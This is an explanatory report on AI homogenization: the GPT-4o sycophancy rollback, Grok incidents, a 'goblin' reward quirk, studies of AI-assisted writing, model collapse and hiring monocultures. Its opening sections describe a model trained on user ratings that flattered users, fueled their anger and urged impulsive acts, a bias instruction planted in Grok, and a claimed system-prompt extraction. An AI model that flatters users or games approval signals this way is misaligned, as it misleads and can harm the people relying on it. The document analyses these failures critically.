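OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the earlier incident in detail. Sycophancy is excessive flattery or agreement. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

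The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

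An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight each signal has:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
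| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If one change moved the weights from the first row to the second, honesty would still be the better strategy, but a second change of the same size would make flattery better.

Fortune (2025) reports another theory, that the system prompt may have caused the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the reversal, and pointed to differences between them. These differences are weak evidence, because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem.

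### What one pleasant answer reveals

Some of ChatGPT's answers were clearly bad even when read on their own. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. But praise for a business plan is not necessarily a fault, because the plan may be good.

If the old version praised 60% of the plans it saw and the new one praised 95%, the new version would be only 1.6 times as likely as the old one to praise a single plan, but about 99 times as likely to praise all of ten unrelated plans. Someone who submits only one plan therefore has almost no way to notice the change. A tester could notice it by submitting many bad plans, or by submitting the same plan twice, once as their own and once as a rival's.

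The flattery was a pattern harm, but it may not have made the content of answers more alike. If two people described the same quarrel from opposite sides, a sycophantic chatbot could tell each that they were right. Both answers would be flattering, but they would contradict each other, and an embedding model might score them as fairly different. OpenAI published no measurements of how similar the answers were, so the incident is evidence of a harmful pattern but not of homogenization in general.

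### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the update

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality | Results were generally good |
| Trials by expert staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt the behavior was "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | None tracked sycophancy |
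| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and the expert testers had no specific instruction to look for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune.

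The trial with users compared two versions over many answers, as a test for a pattern harm should. But it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. It also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn such ratings is likely to do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. Developers who used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models had a similar problem.

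OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers and later described this as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who enjoys hearing that a plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up months before the plan fails.

### Who could have been affected

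About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and GPT-4o was its default model. That figure is a rough upper limit on how many people were exposed to the update. OpenAI has not published how many received a flattering answer.

The possible audience for Grok's posts is harder to estimate. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed after SpaceX acquired xAI, reports about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X in March 2026. According to Social Media Today, only about 117 million of them used Grok. Both figures date from months after the incident, and neither measures how many people saw the posts.

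Many people could read the same Grok post and compare it with others, but most ChatGPT answers had only one reader, so users had to share their private conversations before anyone could see a pattern.

Whether a fault spreads to other products depends partly on where it is. Grok's fault was in the instructions for its X account, not in the underlying model, and xAI said its other services were unaffected. In *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, Gold reported for CNN that users could still chat with Grok privately while its public account was frozen, which fits xAI's statement.

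The fault in OpenAI's update was in the trained model, so any product that received the same version could have had the same fault. But in both of its statements, OpenAI discussed only GPT-4o in ChatGPT and did not say whether other companies' products received the update. Neither incident is therefore a confirmed example of a bottleneck as NIST uses the term.

### A shared provider and similar models

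Each fault reached many people because they all used the same company's chatbot. The faulty instructions applied only to Grok, and OpenAI's update changed only its own model, so anyone who disliked either chatbot's new behavior could have switched to an unaffected competitor. The incidents are therefore not evidence of correlated errors across companies.

Several chatbots can fail at the same time even if their models are not similar. In September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had technical problems on the same morning, and ITPro could not establish a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* traces Grok's failure to a data center in Memphis that other companies also used. If a shared data center did take down several services, the outage is not evidence of how similar their answers normally are, because the services would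 have given no answers.

### What a reversal can undo

Central control lets a company remove a fault almost as quickly as it introduced it. xAI stopped Grok's public replies with one decision, and OpenAI reduced the flattery overnight by editing a prompt. Neither company had to persuade users to install anything. When people run their own copies of a faulty model, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make them use it. Some people make a similar argument for having employers share one hiring algorithm.

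A quick reversal still depends on someone noticing the fault. Grok's instructions were active for 16 hours, while OpenAI took about five days from the start of the release to the end of the reversal. OpenAI took longer partly because it had to replace a model without interrupting ChatGPT, whereas xAI could switch off one account. But OpenAI also spent two days monitoring the new version before concluding there was a problem.

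An update can also have effects that remain after it is reversed. By July 9, xAI had replaced Grok 3 with a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to xAI's explanation, reported by Willison (2025). xAI had to change the prompt again. Similarly, restoring the old GPT-4o could not undo any decisions users had already made on the updated version's advice.

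The same control allows a company to introduce a bias deliberately. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in February 2025 someone at xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An answer that named somebody else as a spreader of misinformation would have looked normal, but users discovered the instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who, it said, had not understood the company's values.

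### Changes to the release process

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioral problems, including those of personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These measures address the failure fairly directly, since testers had doubts before the release but those doubts did not stop it.

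xAI had already promised reforms two months before the July incident. In May, Grok had answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, promised to publish its prompts, and said that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. These measures did not prevent the July incident. Publishing a prompt gives outsiders a complete picture only if no other software adds instructions to it.

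After July, xAI deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt. It also said it had rerun the threads that triggered the posts and added monitoring and checks before release, but gave few details. An earlier statement said xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter can catch slurs and praise for Hitler but would do little against flattery.

### Goblins in 2026

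OpenAI had a similar but milder problem with later models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless. But after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started measuring how often the model's verbal habits occurred. It found that "goblin" had become 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT's answers.

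The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. The habit also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the model's own answers, some of which mentioned goblins, became examples for further training.

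This fault was harder to reverse than the flattery because it had built up over several versions, so OpenAI had no single update to undo. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its programming assistant, Codex.

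The tests for sycophancy that OpenAI had promised a year earlier were not designed to find a habit like this. Counting a word is easy, but someone first has to suspect it. In this case, a researcher who had encountered a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include them in the count. Someone also has to judge whether the word is out of place. When OpenAI checked for other creatures, it found that its models also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

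## Effects of uniform output on people and on later models

A chatbot's habits spread further if its users adopt them, and even further if later models are trained on what those users publish. Several teams have tested the first step in randomized experiments and found that people who work with AI tend to produce more similar work. There is less evidence for the later steps.

### Stories that became better and more alike

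In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to each write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of requesting one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

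| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as suitability for publication | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, from 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increases are each less than one point out of 100, but the scores of stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases come to 11% and 9% of that range. Writers who had done worst on a short test of creativity benefited most from the ideas, while those who had done best benefited little.

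Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while readers as a whole get less variety. However, their design made convergence likely, because every AI-generated idea for a story about the open seas came from the same one-line prompt, which the writers could not change. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that a different prompt to the same model could make the structure of students' essays more varied instead of less.

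The finding held up under a fairly severe check. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the stories again with three other embedding models. Stories by writers who could request one AI idea were still more alike than unaided ones. The result reversed under a common correction, which subtracts the average vector from each story's vector and rescales the remainder to a standard length. Liu and Shu attribute the reversal to the rescaling. AI-assisted stories lie close to the average, so little remains after the subtraction, and rescaling magnifies the noise. Without the rescaling, the effect returned. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, which can raise similarity scores. With story length held constant, one embedding model gave a smaller effect of 0.21 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance.

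Other experiments have mostly found that AI makes people's work more similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for an object.

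### Indian writers with American suggestions

A model can also make one group's writing more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the writers, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. For Indian writers, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

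The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts within each country also became more alike, but by less. Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other to see which country's writing shifted more toward the other's. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12.

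Few people gave up their favorite festival. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without suggestions and five of 36 did with them, which is almost the same share. But people's descriptions changed. An unaided account of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one mentioned family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Even the emails, which call for no cultural references, became somewhat less distinctive. A program correctly guessed the writer's country for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them.

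No reader would object to a single cheerful paragraph about Diwali, so any harm must come from many such paragraphs being alike. The evidence for this harm is less certain than the published statistics imply, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

### Work published since ChatGPT

Experiments with a fixed task can't show whether the work people publish is converging. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. Many such programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among the programs that set this number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when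 ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

The number is usually harmless, so Burtch also measured similarity in two broader ways. One compares the text of the programs, such as variable names. The other uses an embedding model for code, which in a test grouped programs by method even when their variable names differed. After ChatGPT's release, entries to the same contest grew more alike in wording, but Burtch found no significant change in approach. The convergence was greatest in routine parts, such as loading data and drawing charts, and absent from the choice of learning algorithm. Burtch attributes this to people making the choices they care about themselves and letting the AI fill in the rest.

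The contrast between wording and approach is less sharp than the paper's summary suggests. When similarity is measured by the average distance between entries, the estimated trend in approach is uncertain enough that it could be as large as the trend in wording. The two trends differ more clearly on a second measure, the number of independent directions the entries span. Contests with more AI-written code also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording. Unlike most office work, Kaggle rewards entrants who find something the others missed.

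In prose, too, rewriting by models affects wording more than meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, summarizes work by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50% but mostly preserved their meaning. Few people have a model rewrite everything, however. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The traces were weaker in abstracts from after language models arrived, but having a model rewrite an abstract weakened them by more than that difference. The paper therefore treats full rewriting as an upper limit on current effects.

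*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reaches a more skeptical conclusion from 44 years of papers at a conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. But these measures describe variety within each paper, which can increase even as papers become more alike. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, suggestions made the Indian writers' vocabulary more varied, and this removed a difference between their texts and the American ones. Shared phrasing is a more relevant measure of homogenization, and it increased in the conference papers. Even without AI terms, shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common in 2021 to 2025 than in the previous decade.

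Some reports that online writing is converging may reflect changes in the length of texts. Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With one embedding model, answers on two large technical sites seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu then replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length from the whole collection. The similarity of these unrelated answers rose just as much, because answers had become longer and this embedding model rates longer texts as more similar. After accounting for length, they found no convergence on the technical sites.

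### After people stop using the tool

Some of the similarity in these experiments comes from text the model wrote. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions supplied about half of the characters in the Indian writers' texts. To show that people themselves have changed, researchers have to test them again without the tool.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 students. All of them worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, half used ChatGPT for creative tasks, and on days 7 and 30 everyone worked alone again. One task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects:

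| Day | Similarity of ideas, never used ChatGPT | Similarity of ideas, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before use | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6, during use | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| 7, after use | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, after use | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group produced more novel and useful ideas while it had the tool, but largely lost this advantage afterwards. Its ideas remained slightly more alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that the uniformity outlasts the benefit, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap in similarity was only 0.03 on day 7 and doubled by day 30, whereas a habit picked up in five days would more likely fade. The last test was also a single task in a follow-up survey, after three weeks in which either group could have used a chatbot.

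In the few studies that tested people again on new tasks, De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that the effect persisted. But they told PsyPost that this evidence is preliminary (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*), and the same caution applies to their results from outside the laboratory.

There is better evidence that AI use can affect later performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomized experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. People who lost AI help after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The experiments did not measure how similar people's work was, and worse performance does not imply more similar work because people can do worse in many different ways.

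### Whether forecasters adopt a model's bias

People might also adopt a model's errors of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events. Three leading models made strongly correlated errors on its questions, so forecasters who consulted different models could still have made the same mistakes.

Spiro chose 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move slightly towards the models' forecasts. But models are often right, so people who merely followed the news would have moved in the same direction. Spiro therefore separated the two influences:

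change in crowd forecast = *a* + *b* × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + *c* × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient *b* measures movement towards the truth, and *c* measures any additional movement towards the models. Spiro estimated *c* at 0.023, which is not significantly different from zero. At that estimate, a model forecast 20 percentage points above the crowd's would have moved the crowd by less than half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd could have moved up to about 1.5 points towards the models, or slightly away from them.

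The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions for an 80% chance. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, and the site uses a median, which barely changes if a few people copy a chatbot.

The timing is also a problem. Spiro took the first crowd forecast after February 1, 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's release, and compared it with forecasts produced in 2025 by models that were not available in early 2023. The study therefore tests whether an early chatbot with similar biases had already affected experts, and provides little evidence about people who use current models every day.

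In another test, Spiro compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that events would happen. Before ChatGPT's release, the patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. For technology, the average error was 0.25 for both. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, though one would expect it to rise if people were learning the models' biases. The change could easily be chance, because the test covered only five subjects and the later period had only 60 questions, six of them on health. Models learn from human writing, so a bias they share with people, as they did before ChatGPT's release, is not evidence that people got it from the models.

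### How a rare category disappears

Model collapse, the loss of rare content, can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly, as an invented example shows:

1. A first model learns from 100 human stories about nurses, two of which have a male nurse. It therefore makes 2% of its nurses men.
2. It writes 100 stories. The chance that none of them has a male nurse is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.
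3. A second model learns only from those 100 stories and reproduces whatever share it finds. It then writes 100 stories for a third model, and so on.

By luck, the number of male nurses may rise to three or four in some generations. But once it reaches zero it stays there, because no later model ever sees one:

| Generations of model-written stories | Chance that male nurses have disappeared |
|---|---|
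| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 53% |

Real models also tend to favor common answers, which speeds up the loss. If preference training squared the probabilities, as in the earlier example of metaphors about time, it would cut the share of male nurses from 2% to 0.04% in one step. A set of 100 stories would then have a 4% chance of including a male nurse.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later versions wrote increasingly strange text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The decline was much smaller when the researchers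 kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

### Keeping the original data

That last result points to the main objection, which is that developers do not usually delete their old data when they generate more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. Replacing the data made models steadily worse, but adding to it kept their errors within a fixed limit.

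In the nurse example, keeping the 100 human stories in the collection also keeps the two male nurses, so their share can never reach zero. Each new batch of 100 stories also has less effect than the one before, because it makes up half of the collection, then a third, then a quarter. The random variation that a batch adds to the overall share is proportional to the square of its fraction, and 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. Replacing the whole collection once adds 1 on the same scale, so accumulating data forever causes less random drift than a single replacement.

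Accumulating data protects against chance losses better than against a consistent preference. If every later model wrote only about female nurses, nine new batches would reduce the share of men to 2 in 1,000. The male nurses would still be in the data, but a model trained on it would rarely write about one. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) describes a related problem in a simplified mathematical model of training, where even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a larger dataset from improving the result. This is compatible with the finding on accumulation, because an error can stay within a limit without shrinking.

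The old data also can't include variety that people produce later. A developer can keep every web page from before 2022 but still needs recent text to teach a model about recent events, and AI may have shaped much of that text.

### From model output to culture and back

Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, describes a complete loop in an article by USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. Models influence what people know and write, and that material then trains the next models. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) makes a similar argument about rare words and expressions, especially in translation. Both describe a plausible process without measuring it, and the evidence for its separate links is uneven:

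| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People's work becomes more alike while they use a model | Observed in randomized experiments, with a small average effect |
| Published work becomes more alike | Observed for the wording of code and for some academic phrasing, with little sign of convergence in approach |
| People's ideas stay more alike after they stop | Preliminary, from a few small studies |
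| Developers train models on model-written text | Observed, often as a deliberate choice |
| Later models lose rare content as a result | Observed in laboratory series, inferred for commercial models |
| Human work that AI has made more uniform makes later models more uniform | Inferred |

OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop was behind its models' mentions of goblins, with a model's own answers becoming examples for further training. This is the closest thing to an observed loop in a commercial product, but it ran inside one company and did not pass through human culture. Tracing a loop that did would require knowing which texts in a training set had been influenced by AI, and even a developer with full access to its data cannot reliably tell.

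## One hiring algorithm used by every employer

Employers who share a hiring algorithm also share its mistakes. Critics of this monoculture worry that employers will hire worse people overall and that some applicants will be rejected everywhere. The debate consists mostly of mathematical models and moral arguments, which support the first worry under fairly narrow conditions. Whether the second is justified depends on what is in limited supply.

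### A better algorithm that leads to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with an algorithm available to both firms. The firms' interviewers make mistakes independently of each other. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

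An invented case with three candidates shows what can go wrong. A is worth 10 to an employer, B is worth 2, and C is worth nothing. A sound ranking puts them in the order A, B, C, while a faulty one overlooks A's talent and gives B, C, A. Each firm's interviewers produce the faulty ranking 40% of the time, and the algorithm does so 20% of the time. Averaged over hiring first and hiring second, a firm can expect to gain:

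| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses interviewers | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.40 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 5.00 instead of the 5.20 it would get if both used interviewers. With separate interviewers, A goes unhired only if both rankings are faulty, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so A goes unhired whenever that ranking is faulty, which is 20% of the time. The total is highest, at 11.20, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its interviewers.

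The two firms can get stuck sharing an algorithm that leaves them both worse off, but only if its error rate is between 16% and about 23%. Below 16%, both firms gain by sharing it. Above 23%, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own interviewers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm to hire must also benefit when the first uses a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

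The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. In some constructed cases the total becomes negative, because a bad hire can cost more than they produce. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm that hires second can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. A better algorithm can make hiring worse, but the model gives no reason to think it usually does.

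### The moral objection to exclusion

Employers repeatedly rejected Kyle Behm's job applications. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book to illustrate the most common objection to monoculture. An applicant rejected under one employer's arbitrary rule may still be hired by an employer with a different rule, but not if every employer uses the same one.

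According to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that systemic exclusion is wrong even if the people it affects share no race, sex or other social category. It is wrong because it closes off a whole range of valuable opportunities to a person. Creel and Hellman even proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending.

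In a later manuscript, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people affected by it could reasonably reject it. Applicants screened out by every firm could reasonably reject monoculture if some cheap and feasible alternative would exclude fewer people. An alternative that merely excluded different people would not count. Creel is concerned with résumé screening, where software selects which applications a recruiter reads. In Creel's view, applicants whom the software screens out have had no chance at the job.

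Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They grant that being considered by a human can have some value, since an interview provides practice and encouragement. But they think this usually matters little to someone who doesn't get the job, so they compare systems by who ends up employed.

That choice greatly affects the result, because several firms can interview the same person but only one can employ them. Suppose ten firms each interview ten of the same 100 applicants. If they share a ranking, the same ten people get all the interviews and the other 90 get none. If each firm chose independently and at random, each applicant would have a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of getting no interview, so about 65 people would get at least one. Real firms would fall somewhere in between. Sharing an algorithm can therefore greatly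 reduce how many people get an interview without changing how many get hired.

### Why the number without work stays the same

Raghavan, who had helped develop the 2021 model, and Hedden argue that critics have misunderstood exclusion. If one firm rejects an applicant and hires a higher-ranked candidate, that candidate is no longer available to the next firm, which may then hire the applicant using the same ranking. The number of people who miss out is fixed as long as the number of jobs is fixed.

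Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one. There are six possible shared rankings. C goes without a job in the two that put C last, which is one third of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, and C goes without a job in two situations:

- Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (three rankings), which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
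- Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which makes another six.

C therefore misses out in 12 of 36 pairs, which is also one third.

The example treats every ranking as equally likely, as if the firms knew nothing about the candidates. When rankings contain information about the candidates, a shared algorithm can change who goes without a job. In the earlier case, exactly one of the three candidates was unemployed whether the firms used the algorithm or interviewers. That candidate was A, the best of the three, 20% of the time when both firms used the algorithm and 16% when they used interviewers.

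Separate algorithms would lead to more hiring if every firm employed anyone who scored above a fixed mark, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes separate algorithms come with more jobs. They acknowledge one exception, that some searches may fail if firms all pursue the same people. They extend the argument to loans and college admissions, because lenders have a roughly fixed sum to lend and colleges a fixed number of places.

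### Groups, chances and repeated rejection

A shared algorithm might be more likely than separate ones to exclude an entire social group, even if the same number of people end up without work. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a group of ten is shut out if the shared ranking puts all its members at the bottom. It seems far less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all rank the group last. But the group could be shut out even if they didn't, because an applicant whom every firm ranks second still gets no job if each firm has a different favorite.

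Which system is more dangerous for groups depends on what one assumes about the algorithms:

| Assumption | Shared algorithm | Separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| All rankings are equally likely | Same risk | Same risk |
| Every algorithm ranks some group last | Certain to exclude a group | May exclude none |
| No algorithm ranks a whole group last | Cannot exclude a group | Could still exclude one |

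Hedden and Raghavan consider none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others, but the risks differ greatly in size. By their formula, if all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a particular group of ten fills all ten places among the unemployed is about 1 in 17 trillion. Bias is a much more likely cause of exclusion than bad luck. Complete exclusion is also an extreme test, since an algorithm that moderately undervalues a group can deprive its members of many jobs without shutting out all of them. Separate algorithms would reduce this harm only if their biases differed. A shared algorithm does make bias easier to find and correct, because one ranking determines the outcomes.

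Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm might leave each applicant either certain to get a job or with no chance of one, whereas separate algorithms would leave most people somewhere in between. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires giving people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to jobs, where some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, separate algorithms may not be fairer. If two people's fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

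The same people might also miss out year after year, but this too can be just as bad with separate algorithms. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed. A shared algorithm that reversed its ranking would leave out a different person the second year.

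If every employer uses the same algorithm, applicants have only one system to study and may learn to raise their scores without becoming better workers. But if employers use different algorithms, applicants benefit from applying to more firms, which favors people who have the time and money to do so.

### What independent judgements add

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024), in which many firms compete for many applicants. The applicants have their own preferences among the firms, and there are too few jobs for everyone. All firms end up with the same cutoff, make offers to everyone who scores above it, and let applicants choose.

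When each firm uses its own algorithm, an applicant gets a job if even one of their scores is above the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, a strong applicant's highest score almost always exceeds a weaker applicant's, so the firms hire almost only the best people. If all the firms share one imperfect algorithm, adding more firms doesn't correct its mistakes. But Peng and Garg's result requires very large scoring errors to be rare. If such errors are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring approaches random selection as the number of firms grows.

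Peng and Garg also found that monoculture benefits successful applicants, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best.

Hedden and Raghavan give three reasons why the informational advantage of separate algorithms may be small. Different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Human recruiters share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. Firms can also look for information that their competitors lack, and when they are free to do so, they achieve at least half of the best possible total value. That bound is not very reassuring, but Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller outside unusual cases.

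Finally, one system can combine many judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared an ordinary shared algorithm, separate algorithms, and an ensemble that gave every firm the average of the separate algorithms' scores. The ensemble chose the best candidates, the separate algorithms came a close second, and the ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind.

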